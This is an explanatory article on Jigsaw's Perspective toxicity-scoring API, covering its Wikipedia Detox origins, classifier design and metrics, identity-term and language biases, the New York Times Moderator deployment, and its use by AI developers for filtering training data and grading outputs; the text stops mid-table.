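# Yasmin Green and Jigsaw's Perspective API for detecting toxic comments

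## Yasmin Green, Jigsaw and the Wikipedia research behind Perspective

Perspective is a free Google service that scores the text of an online comment by how likely people are to find it toxic, which roughly means rude enough to make someone leave the discussion. Jigsaw, the Google unit that builds technology against threats such as harassment, extremism and censorship, launched it in February 2017. Perspective is an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another and get answers back, so a newspaper or forum can build it into its own comment software. It uses machine learning to spot toxic comments (Jigsaw, 2021). People label a large number of comments, and software learns from those examples which features of a text go with each label. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

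Yasmin Green, Jigsaw's chief executive, has argued publicly that models of this kind can help moderators cope with the volume of abuse and improve online conversation. Jared Cohen, who led Jigsaw from 2010, when it was called Google Ideas, made her his first hire, according to the Election Task Force's profile *Yasmin Green*. She was head of strategy and operations there, according to the conference organiser YES Ukraine. The unit became Jigsaw in February 2016. Green was its head of research and development when Perspective came out in 2017, and she became chief executive in July 2022.

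Green and Jigsaw took up the problem that online discussions produce more comments than people can check for abuse. Wikipedia's volunteer editors coordinate their work on talk pages, which are attached to every article and user page, and some of what they write to each other there is abusive. In a 2015 survey of editors by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, about 38% of respondents said they had experienced harassment, and more than half of that group felt less motivated to contribute afterwards. The survey was opt-in, and editors with a bad experience to report may have been more likely to respond, so the 38% is an unreliable estimate for editors at large. In a February 2017 blog post, the Foundation said that discussions received 24,000 edits a day, of which human readers could check only a small fraction. News publishers had the same problem with comments on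 their articles, and had to either have someone read them or do without them.

Ellery Wulczyn, a data scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, did the research that led to Perspective with Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon of Jigsaw. Green did not do it herself. Their joint project, Detox, began in early 2016, and by July Wulczyn was presenting it to Wikipedia's editors, according to their community newspaper, The Signpost (2016). In *WikiDetox Visualization*, a 2019 paper from Jigsaw and Cornell Tech, Qu, Thain and Hua trace Perspective to Detox "and a few others", and say that Jigsaw trained its models on the Wikipedia data alongside other datasets.

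### Building the classifier

Detox dealt with personal attacks, which are a narrower category than toxicity and which Wikipedia has a written policy against. The aim was to label every comment in the history of the English talk pages, but paying people to read them all would have cost too much. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) describe paying people to label a small part of the comments and building a classifier to label the rest. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score how strongly a new text belongs to a category.

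The researchers collected comments from the revision history of Wikipedia's talk pages, which keeps a copy of each page after every edit, and treated the text added by each edit as a comment. A snapshot of the current pages would have missed many comments, because editors tend to remove attacks quickly and users clear out their own pages. The revision history yielded 95 million comments up to 2015, and 63 million remained after the researchers filtered out bots and administrative templates. Some of the worst abuse is probably still missing, because administrators can remove a revision from the public record altogether, and a personal attack is a valid reason for doing so.

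In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks, or about 340 examples, which is not many to train a classifier on. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom administrators had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The combined set has 115,737 comments and roughly 13,500 attacks, more than 97% of which come from the sample around blocks. This was a sensible and efficient way to find abuse, but it meant that nearly all the classifier's examples of abuse came from people whom administrators had already blocked for it, so any kind of attack that administrators tend to overlook would be underrepresented.

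At least ten paid annotators judged each comment through the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower, marking whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question on a set of 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Annotators had to pass a ten-question test to start, and one in ten of the questions after that was also a test question. About 2% of annotators had to leave the job because their accuracy on the test questions fell below 70%.

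The ten annotators disagreed on most comments. The traditional way to choose a label is a majority vote, which treats a comment that seven of ten people call an attack the same as one that all ten call an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues compared this with keeping the split of opinion, so that seven out of ten becomes 0.7, and found that keeping the split worked better. With the strongest model, a simple neural network, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the share of annotators who saw an attack rose from 58.77 to 68.17, where 100 would mean identical rankings. More surprisingly, the model also got better at predicting the majority label. A score from a model trained on the split is a forecast of the share of annotators who would call the comment an attack.

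The classifier takes in text as character n-grams, which are runs of one to five consecutive characters. The word "idiot" yields "id", "dio", "idiot" and so on. The misspelling "idi0t" gets past a list of banned words, but it still contains the fragment "idi", which the classifier can give weight to. Character n-grams outperformed whole words in every pairing the researchers tried, and the researchers suspect misspelled expletives are the reason.

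The classifier takes only the text of a comment as input, with no information about who wrote it, what that person wrote before or what the comment was replying to. The researchers left this information out so that anyone could probe the model by typing sentences into it, and so that it would work on sites other than Wikipedia. "This is not ground-breaking machine learning research," Wulczyn told Vice; the aim was to apply a fairly well-known method at a scale that made the problem visible.

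### How it compared with people

To test how well their classifier could substitute for annotators, the researchers collected twenty labels for each of 8,000 labelled comments they had held back from training. They randomly split each comment's labels into two groups of ten and treated one group as the truth. They then used between one and ten labels from the other group to predict that truth, and had the classifier predict it too. They repeated this 25 times and averaged the results.

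The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. On the scale used here, 50 is no better than random guessing, and 100 means every attack scores higher than every harmless comment. The rank correlation is the same measure as before.

| Source of the prediction | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 88.54 | 53.58 |
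| Three annotators | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| Five annotators | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| Ten annotators | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| Detox classifier | 97.19 | 66.02 |

The classifier beat three annotators on both measures and matched five on AUC, which is a good result for a simple model. The annotators were crowd-workers who had passed a ten-question test, so Vice overstated the result when it wrote that the algorithm was as reliable as a team of three human moderators. The annotators and the classifier were both trying to predict the opinion of ten other crowd-workers. The experiment shows that the classifier could stand in for that particular crowd, but it did not test whether the crowd was right by Wikipedia's standards.

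An AUC of 97 also makes the classifier look better than it would to a moderator using it. AUC is based on comparing pairs of comments, but a moderator needs a threshold, a score above which to treat a comment as an attack. The threshold affects both precision, the share of flagged comments that really are attacks, and recall, the share of all attacks that the classifier flags. Raising it generally increases precision and lowers recall. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, where precision and recall were both 0.63. Since the score predicts a share of annotators, this threshold flags a comment when the classifier predicts that more than about four in ten people would object to it. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless comments that get flagged, was 0.0034.

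Among 10,000 ordinary talk-page comments, about 90 will be attacks. With a recall of 0.63, the classifier catches about 57 of them and misses 33. It also flags 0.34% of the 9,910 harmless comments, which is about 34. More than a third of the 91 flagged comments are therefore harmless. This share is high despite the tiny false-positive rate because harmless comments outnumber attacks by more than a hundred to one.

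How much this matters depends on how the 91 comments are used. They would help a moderator with time to read them all, because 57 are attacks, compared with about one in 91 comments picked at random. Using the algorithm to delete comments automatically would be hard to defend. Wulczyn told Vice, "I myself am very wary of using machine learning methods to make automatic decisions," and suggested that the algorithm might help to triage incidents instead.

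The threshold was in any case chosen for research. When precision equals recall, there are as many false alarms as misses, so the classifier's count of attacks in a large body of comments is about right even though it misclassifies many individual comments. The researchers checked that this also held within subgroups, such as comments by logged-in users, before relying on it.

### What the classifier found about attackers

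The analysis covers 2.2 million comments from 2015. It is best known for finding that about 3.1% of anonymous comments, which on Wikipedia are those posted under an IP address without an account, were attacks, compared with 0.5% of comments from registered users. But anonymous users wrote only 191,460 of the comments, so they were responsible for less than half of the attacks. The Wikimedia Foundation's post attributes 67% of attacks to registered users. Banning anonymous comments would therefore have left most of the attacks in place, even if none of the banned users had gone on to register.

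Almost 80% of attacks came from more than 9,000 users who had each made fewer than five that year. Another 34 users made more than 20 each and accounted for almost 9% of attacks, so moderators could have noticeably reduced the total by dealing with a few dozen accounts. About 30% of attacks came from experienced editors who had written over 100 comments that year. These are counts of accounts and IP addresses, and one person can use several, so abuse may be somewhat more concentrated among a few people than the figures show.

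Wulczyn and colleagues also measured how often attacks led to moderation. Within seven days, a warning or block followed 11.3% of the comments that the classifier had flagged. Some of those comments were false alarms, so the researchers divided by the classifier's precision, 0.63, and got 17.9%. This is the source of the often-repeated figure that about 18% of attacks led to any action. The correction assumes that no warnings or blocks followed false alarms. More importantly, the figure doesn't count removal, the most common remedy, unless a warning or block came with it. The researchers themselves say that editors usually remove attacks quickly. It is safer to read the 18% as the share of attacks that had consequences for the attacker.

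On the same page, 15.6% of the comments neighbouring an attack were also attacks, compared with 0.7% of those neighbouring a harmless comment. Perhaps one attack provokes another, in which case a moderator who stepped in early could prevent several. Attacks may also cluster because some topics and people attract abuse, and stepping in early would then achieve less. The timing data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers suggest only that early intervention might help.

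### The authors' doubts and Wikimedia's trial

The annotators agreed with one another only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This was in line with other crowdsourced studies of abuse, and it reflects how people differ over what counts as an attack. But it means that all the figures above depend on fairly uncertain labels.

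Wulczyn and colleagues were more worried about who the annotators were. They knew little about the 4,053 people who had labeled the comments, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's editors and whose labels might carry biases that the classifier would reproduce. They asked, "Who defines the truth for the property in question?" and left the question open. The foundation's post added more practical limits. The model worked only in English, dealt with blatant attacks, and was not very good at identifying threats, which are arguably what a moderator would most want to catch. Wulczyn was also concerned about what would happen once people knew that a machine was reading their comments and began writing to get around it.

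The foundation's anti-harassment team tested Detox in 2017 and confirmed some of these doubts. The tool flagged neutral uses of the word "gay" and missed sarcasm. These examples don't show how often such errors occurred, but one would expect both from the design. If a word appears mostly in insults in the training comments, its fragments acquire a high weight, which also applies when the word is merely descriptive. Perspective later had the same problem. Sarcasm is missed because the individual words are polite and the insult lies in the context, which the researchers had chosen to leave out.

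Jigsaw kept trying to bring the work back to Wikipedia. In 2019 Qu and colleagues presented a display that used Perspective to score talk-page comments and showed the toxic ones as particles on a globe. A visitor could click on a particle, read the comment and press a button marked "Detox", and a bot would delete the comment from Wikipedia on the visitor's behalf. A person still made the decision, as Wulczyn had wanted, but that person no longer had to be an editor who knew the page. The foundation had not adopted the original tool, Detox, and in June 2019 a member of its staff said that nobody there was using it.

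## The 2017 launch and how Perspective scored a comment

Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team released Perspective on February 23, 2017. Its first model scored toxicity and worked only in English. Publishers could ask for access to the API, and anyone could type a sentence into a public demo to see its score. Google's announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, described an "early-stage technology" that had learned from hundreds of thousands of human-labelled comments. The Ringer reported that the data came from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other sources. The Times supplied its moderators' decisions, and crowd-workers judged the Wikipedia comments. Jigsaw published only part of the data because some contributors did not want their comments made public.

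Google proposed that publishers use Perspective to flag comments for moderators, show people the likely toxicity of a comment as they typed it, or let readers sort a discussion by toxicity. All three uses left the decision to a person. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Wulczyn had given similar advice about Detox.

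### From a comment to a set of scores

A publisher's software sends Perspective a comment and a list of attributes to score, and Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute. In an example from Jigsaw's documentation, "You are an idiot" gets a toxicity score of 0.8. As in Detox, the model has no information about the writer or the comment being answered. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit missing from its documentation. Perspective could therefore miss an insult at the end of a long comment.

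Toxicity is the main attribute. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists severe toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack, profanity and sexually explicit language. "You are an idiot" should score high as an insult and low as a threat. Severe toxicity is meant for very hateful comments and is less sensitive to friendly swearing. A plugin guide for the forum software Discourse gives the example of an affectionate sentence with a swear word, which the toxicity model would flag but the severe toxicity model would not. Jigsaw also offered attributes based on the Times's moderation records, such as whether a comment was incoherent or likely to be rejected.

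The scores have no effect until the publisher chooses a threshold. A plugin from the Coral Project, which makes comment software for publishers, rejected comments scoring above 0.8 unless the publisher changed the setting. Jigsaw advised against this kind of automatic decision, but the API did not prevent it. Researchers have generally used thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7.

### The definition and the labels

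Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The definition concerns manner, so a politely worded false claim can get a low score. In the launch demo, Nieman Lab found "Climate changes naturally" among the least toxic comments on climate change.

The annotators' instructions differed from Perspective's published definition. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, quote instructions that count a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". The published definition requires both conditions, but the words "or otherwise" make either one sufficient. An annotator could label a rude comment toxic even if nobody would leave over it, or a civil comment toxic because it would put people off. Hartmann and colleagues conclude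 that Perspective's training labels do not correspond to its published definition.

Jigsaw was not consistent about this. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, an article about Jigsaw's public competitions, quotes label descriptions that join the two conditions, so the mismatch may affect only some of the data. It probably matters little for blatant abuse, which meets both conditions, but more for swearing among friends.

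At least ten crowd-workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. They also marked whether the comment was insulting, threatening, profane, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity, and Jigsaw trained separate models on those answers.

### What a score does not mean

A toxicity score does not measure severity. A mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that many people miss. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, a study of posts about US immigration, gave this limitation as its main reason for using language models instead of Perspective in 2025.

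According to Jigsaw's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. The Detox scores worked this way. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and that the scores do not reliably correspond to annotator agreement or to how common toxicity is on a real site.

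Because half the dataset was toxic, a score could greatly overstate the chance that a comment is toxic on a site where toxic comments are rare. If scores are true probabilities on that dataset, there are four toxic comments for every harmless one among those scoring 0.8. On a site where one comment in a hundred is toxic, there are 99 harmless comments for each toxic one, compared with one in the dataset. For every four toxic comments scoring 0.8, there would then be 99 harmless ones, so the probability that such a comment is toxic would be 4 in 103, or about 4%. Even a comment scoring 0.99 would have only a 50% chance of being toxic. The calculation assumes that the site's toxic and harmless comments score like those in the dataset, so it is not an estimate for any real publisher.

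Rescaling the scores doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect a moderator who starts with the highest-scoring comments and works down. It matters much more to a publisher that deletes everything above 0.8, or to a researcher who counts the comments above 0.8 and reports the total as the amount of toxicity.

### From word vectors to a multilingual model

The Detox classifier worked on fragments of words. According to Rieder and Skop's reconstruction, Perspective's later production models turned each whole word into a list of numbers called a word vector. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, so a neural network trained on one insult can recognise a related one. But a word outside the model's vocabulary has no vector of its own.

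Tests from launch week suggest that unfamiliar words were a problem from the start. The Ringer got 95% for "stupid" but 2% for "snowflake", then a fashionable political insult. "Trumpkin" and a string of gibberish both scored 34%, which is consistent with the model treating all unknown words alike. In *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse* (2017), Roberts reported that "nice work, libtard" scored 4%. Lucas Dixon of Jigsaw replied that the system would improve with use and did not need to be 100% accurate to make people more willing to join a discussion.

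According to *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a critical post on the ConceptNet blog, names such as "DeShawn" also raised the toxicity score, and Jigsaw attributed this error to how Perspective handled words outside its vocabulary. The post adds that typical white American names were all in the vocabulary. Jigsaw's explanation may well be right, but it doesn't change the effect on people called DeShawn.

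Jigsaw added Spanish in 2018 and later French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Russian, training a separate model for each language. These separate models worked badly for comments that mix languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model for many languages that has no fixed vocabulary.

The new model takes in text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At each position it computes a weighted combination of blocks of one to four bytes. It learns which fragments are useful, whereas older models started from a fixed list of words. It then shortens the sequence to save time and passes it to a transformer, a neural network that relates each part of a text to the others. The last layer produces the scores.

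The team first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text. Half of that text came from the web and half from a collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages, including some that Perspective's users had submitted for scoring. The team then trained it on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English, taken from comments sent to Perspective and translations of them. In tests on twelve languages, its average AUC was 0.919, or 91.9 on the scale used for Detox. Results ranged from 0.819 for Indonesian to 0.977 for English.

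| Test set | Earlier Perspective (AUC) | New model (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| English comments sent to Perspective | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| Russian comments sent to Perspective | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Jigsaw's multilingual competition | 0.877 (without Turkish) | 0.937 |
| Mixed-language comments sent to Perspective | 0.716 | 0.902 |
| Mixed-language comments from the competition | 0.752 | 0.945 |

The new model was no real improvement over the earlier system in English or Russian, but it was far better on mixed-language comments. Part of that gain came from comments in languages the earlier system did not support, which the researchers had it score as English. Jigsaw and Google ran these tests themselves, largely on private data.

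On December 9, 2021, Jigsaw used the model to launch Perspective in ten more languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters), Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish. The seven older languages, including English and German, stayed on their previous models for the time being. Perspective eventually supported 18 languages, including Swedish.

### Identity terms

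In Perspective's best-known error, "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity, while "I am a man" was rated among the least toxic phrases, according to Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017). A list by the writer David Auerbach, preserved in the AI Incident Database, gives "Jews are human" a score of 72%. Jigsaw responded that Perspective was an early-stage technology that "will naturally improve over time", according to Roberts's *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (2017).

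Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that Jigsaw had checked the labels before launch and looked at the training data again after users found the errors. Most of the comments that mentioned race, religion or gender identities were correctly labelled toxic. The data had too few harmless comments containing the same words, so more data of the same kind would not have fixed the errors. Detox had the same problem with the word "gay".

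Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw published a remedy in 2018. They listed 51 identity terms and measured the bias by inserting them into toxic and harmless template sentences. They then added Wikipedia articles containing the terms to the training data as non-toxic examples, until the proportion of toxic text for each term matched that of the data as a whole. According to the abstract on Lucy Vasserman's Google Research page, this reduced the bias without compromising the model's overall quality. The fix was sensible because it supplied the missing examples, but it helped only with the listed terms and relied on encyclopedia articles, which are not much like comments.

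Some of the bias remained. In a later test, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found that "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3%. Neither score would reach a normal threshold, but the first comment would appear well above the second in a list sorted by toxicity.

Jigsaw also ran a public competition to reduce this bias, using about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Annotators had marked which identities each comment mentioned, so entrants could measure errors on real comments as well as templates. Hartmann and colleagues, who criticise Perspective severely, say commercial providers are rarely this open about a failure.

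Researchers found the same fault in newly supported languages when they tested their 2022 model. They measured how often a toxic sentence without an identity term scored higher than a harmless sentence with it. For some Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the result was 0.5 or less, no better than guessing. They concluded that the model needed more work to remove bias.

### Dialect and language

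Hartmann and colleagues reviewed research that found that Perspective and academic classifiers disproportionately flag African-American English. When Fortune (2019) asked about racial bias, Jigsaw's representative said that "context really matters" and that the team was paying attention to it when structuring its data. He did not say where the annotators came from, or whether Jigsaw would tell them more about commenters' race, as researchers had suggested. He pointed to model cards, which document a model's performance and suitable uses and can warn publishers about a bias, but don't change any scores.

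Jigsaw later had the same comments labelled by separate groups of Americans who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. The groups differed significantly in how they labelled comments about identity. This suggests that the choice of annotators contributed to the bias. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders can't establish how much it contributed, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled Perspective's training data.

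Perspective gave German tweets higher toxicity scores than their English translations. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines in the original and in English translation. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Italian tweets translated in the same way hardly changed in score, which suggests that machine translation wasn't softening the insults. If Perspective had been used as an automatic filter, about four times as many tweets would have been moderated in German as in translation.

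The German scores also clustered at a few exact values, which made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. This points to a fault in the model. The researchers collected these scores in 2022 and 2023. In December 2021, Jigsaw was still using its older model for German and planned to switch to the new one, so the results may not apply to the final version.

In Hindi, Perspective instead scored abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A moderator relying on those scores would have missed the Hindi insult. The example is a single word, however, and the study probably tested a version without Hindi support, which Jigsaw added that December. In Jigsaw's tests, the new model reached an AUC of 0.968 on Hindi written in Latin letters.

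### Comments without their context

People who condemn hate speech often quote it, and Perspective had trouble distinguishing their comments from hate speech. In a test by researchers at Oxford and other institutions, it correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of statements that denounced hate while quoting or referring to it, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. It recognised 66% of hate speech containing a slur. The researchers wrote the test sentences to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often Perspective misclassified ordinary comments. They also predate the 2022 model.

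The information needed to judge a comment is often in the rest of the conversation. Jigsaw studied this with the Athens University of Economics and Business in 2020. When annotators saw the previous comment, they found some posts more toxic and others less, and a significant number of labels were reversed. But giving classifiers the same context did not seem to improve them, according to Perspective API's *Research*. Jigsaw therefore had some reason to keep scoring comments on their own, although the reversed labels show that some of the labels it trained on were wrong in context.

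Even with context, people disagree about what is toxic, so no single score can suit everyone. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning classifiers such as Perspective to individual users could improve accuracy by 86% on average.

### Performance in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons are mostly unfavourable to Perspective. On two kinds of toxic language, *Optimus* (2025) reports an average F1 of 70% for Perspective, 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service, and 90.3% for the researchers' own classifier, which is based on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-Chat. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found that Perspective's accuracy was no better than chance. F1 and accuracy, unlike AUC, depend on the threshold for counting a comment as toxic, so a badly chosen threshold could account for some of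 the poor results.

These studies also used other people's labels, whereas Jigsaw's strongest results came from comments sent to Perspective and labelled for Jigsaw. The difference in labels matters most when researchers use a toxicity score to measure something else. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study of political incivility in tweets by members of Congress, in which Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold. A tweet can be uncivil without being likely to drive anyone out of a discussion, so the poor result is partly due to the choice of tool. In another 2025 study in their review, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in real-world settings, but still better than the academic models.

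## Who used Perspective, from the New York Times to AI developers

The New York Times and Jigsaw announced their partnership on September 20, 2016, before Perspective existed. Poynter reported that the paper then had 14 moderators for about 11,000 comments a day. By June 2017, it was receiving about 12,000 a day. The moderators read almost every comment before publication, so the Times could open only about 10% of its articles to comments.

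Much of the Times moderators' work depended on context. According to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*, a reader could call liberals in general "snowflakes" but could not call another commenter one. New moderators needed a year to become proficient.

Bassey Etim, the Times's community editor, explained the deal with Jigsaw in *The Times Sharply Increases Articles Open for Comments, Using Google's Technology*. The Times supplied anonymised comments, and Jigsaw built a model to predict what a Times moderator would do with a new one. Jigsaw trained the model on more than 16 million comments that Times staff had moderated since 2007. Its task was broader than detecting toxicity, because the Times also rejects polite comments that lack substance. The Times, Jigsaw and the design company Instrument then built a review system, Moderator, around the model.

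### How Moderator worked

The Times's old software listed comments in the order they arrived. Moderator shows each comment as a dot on a histogram, positioned by the probability that a Times moderator would reject it. It also predicts the reason for rejection, such as "inflammatory" or "insubstantial". At first, most comments got a summary score based on their potential for obscenity, their toxicity and their likelihood of rejection.

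The histogram let staff approve comments in batches. A moderator could read the comments with a 15% to 20% chance of rejection and, if they were acceptable, approve everything from 0% to 20% without reading the rest. This works as long as the model ranks comments in roughly the right order. If it scores an insult far too low, the comment can be approved unread. New insults were the obvious danger. Etim told The Verge, for its article *Alphabet is helping The New York Times automatically flag offensive comments*, that there was "no historical record" of moderators having to reject "orange menace".

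The Times also let the software approve some comments by itself, and by June 2017 the software was approving about 20% of comments. Etim described a test on more than 8,300 comments that the opinion section received in one day. If Moderator had approved every comment scoring 10% or less, it would have let through about 1,500. Human moderators would have flagged 22 of those, or about 1.5%. Etim thought people might have made nearly as many mistakes.

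The figures are the paper's own and cover one day in one section, but the result is believable. A classifier that looks for rare abuse produces many false alarms, as the Detox figures showed. Approving the lowest-scoring comments is much easier, because if most comments are acceptable, very few of the lowest-scoring ones will be bad. The Times could also choose how far to rely on the model in each section. In *The New York Times, with a little help from automation* (Nieman Lab, 2017), Etim said that some sections might remain entirely human-moderated while others with low rejection rates could be automated.

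### The 80% target

On June 13, 2017, the Times opened all its top stories to comments for eight hours on weekdays. CNN (2017) reported that this would raise the share of articles open to comments to about 25%, and that the paper hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year. Etim told Poynter (2017) that the other 20% would probably stay closed. Those articles included breaking news with few established facts, where readers might speculate about a culprit, and obituaries of notorious people.

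The Times fell far short of 80%. In May 2018 CJ Adams, a product manager at Jigsaw, wrote in *New York Times* (2018) that the newspaper had tripled the number of articles open to comments, which would raise the share from about 10% to about 30%. In Jigsaw's 2021 press release, however, the Times's community editor, Marcia Loughran, said that Perspective had allowed an increase of "about a third", which would raise it from 10% to only 13%. Loughran may have been counting from a later date or meant that about a third of articles were now open.

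An independent count supports the larger increase. In *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, Rajadesingan (2026) analysed 79,824 Times articles from twelve months before the change and the corresponding months four years later. The estimates account for factors such as an article's length and its page in the print edition.

| Type of article | Open to comments before Moderator | Open to comments afterwards |
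|---|---|---|
| Contentious social issues, such as abortion or gun rights | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| Everything else | 8.8% | 24.8% |

The Times more than doubled its share of articles open to comments but got only about a third of the way to the 80% target. In *Reporting the Community Beat* (2021), McInnis, Ajmani and colleagues write that the Times enabled comments on almost all articles in 2017, but they seem to have mistaken the target for the result.

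Doubling the share was still a considerable achievement, because the moderation team hardly grew. In 2021 McInnis and colleagues put the team at about 10 to 15 people, compared with 14 in 2016. One moderator told them that the AI component was "by far the most important development", because the team could handle much more volume. Others said that Moderator sometimes gave a comment a 98% score for no reason they could see, and that it missed trolls who changed one word of a rejected comment and posted it again.

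Rajadesingan warns that the before-and-after comparison can't establish that Moderator caused the increase. The Times was gaining subscribers rapidly, and there was no similar paper without AI to compare it with. The moderators' accounts make it likely that the software was responsible for much of the change, but they don't show exactly how much. Moderator did not remove the need for staff. In *The Comments Section*, a help page for readers, the Times still gives "staffing constraints" as the reason some articles have no comments.

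The extra comments don't seem to have been much worse. In a sample of 120,000 published comments on social issues, Rajadesingan found that the share the Times would probably have rejected fell from 27.3% to 26.9%. The share of toxic comments rose from 1.9% to 2.9%, a large relative increase but still a small part of the total. Rajadesingan measured both shares with Perspective's own models, including ones that Jigsaw had trained on Times data, so the models could easily miss the same bad comments that Moderator missed. His team checked 200 comments by hand and found the models about equally accurate in both periods, which makes the comparison more trustworthy.

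### Other publishers and platforms

Roberts (2017) reports in *New York Times Opens Up Comments With Google-backed AI* that The Economist also experimented with Jigsaw's tools in the months before June 2017, but the Times was the first to deploy them widely. The Wikimedia Foundation, Jigsaw's original partner, tested Detox but did not adopt it.

Perspective then spread largely through companies that supply comment sections to other websites. Vox Media's Coral, OpenWeb and Disqus all used it, so one integration could bring it to many publishers. OpenWeb had 100 million monthly active users, according to Jigsaw's 2021 release. El País, Le Monde, the Portuguese publisher Cofina and Reddit also used Perspective.

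Some used Perspective differently from the Times. Coral and OpenWeb warned people before they posted a comment, so they could reword it. Cofina used Perspective to moderate comments in its sports and financial newspapers, and said it had reduced human moderation by 60%, saving at least two hours a day. The gaming platform FACEIT went furthest, using toxicity scores to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator. This was close to the automated moderation that Jigsaw's researchers had advised against in 2017.

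FACEIT reported a 20% fall in toxic messages. Jigsaw published this figure and Cofina's in a press release without explaining how the companies arrived at them. If FACEIT counted toxic messages with Perspective, some of the fall could have come from players learning to phrase insults in ways the tool missed.

### What the usage figures show

Jigsaw announced in February 2021 that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. It worked in six languages at the time and eventually in 18. In January 2026, Jigsaw wrote to users that Perspective had helped "thousands of partners", according to a copy of the message that qixils (2026) posted on GitHub in *Add Perspective API*. All these figures come from Jigsaw, which did not define "partners" in the message.

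The 500 million figure is the number of requests, not the number of comments Perspective helped to moderate. A website that checks a comment while someone is typing may send several requests for it. Researchers also send old comments in bulk, and a site can request a score and then ignore it. Around 2021, Jigsaw's engineers noticed that requests would sometimes spike, according to OODA Loop.

The Times's 12,000 comments a day would have made up about one in every 40,000 requests to Perspective, assuming one request per comment. The newspaper's experience is the best evidence of how Perspective worked in a newsroom, but it is very limited evidence of what most requests were for.

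### Filtering and grading language models

AI developers also used Perspective to limit toxic language in their models. A large language model learns to write by predicting the next words in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and can learn to produce abuse from that text. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

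Developers generally graded output with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington made up of sentence beginnings chosen to elicit toxic completions. The developer has the model complete each one, sends the completions to Perspective and uses the scores to measure how readily the model produces toxic text. Vasserman called this the standard technique. The technique can't establish that a model is safe in any wider sense, since a model could give dangerous advice politely and get a very low toxicity score.

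Developers filter training data by removing text that Perspective rates as toxic. Vasserman warned that it was easy to remove too much. People harass some groups so often that removing toxic text can also remove much of the ordinary discussion of those groups, and the resulting model may be unable to talk about them. Perspective's known bias against harmless comments containing identity terms would make this worse.

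Hartmann and colleagues point to a further problem when developers use the same tool to filter training data and evaluate the resulting model. Suppose Perspective wrongly rates harmless sentences about gay people as toxic. A developer who filters with it removes those sentences, and the model learns to write fewer of them. The model then scores well on Perspective, partly because it avoids a subject that Perspective misjudges. Veiled insults that Perspective misses stay in the training data, so the model learns to imitate them, and the evaluation misses them too. Some researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train new classifiers, then judged those classifiers by how well they agreed with Perspective.

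The reasoning is sound, and the remedy is to grade models with human judgments or an independent classifier. But Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much this circularity had distorted results, and they describe their evidence for it as qualitative.

### How researchers came to depend on it

Hartmann and colleagues found the 241 papers in their review by searching three databases and following citations. They sorted them by use.

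| Use of Perspective | Papers |
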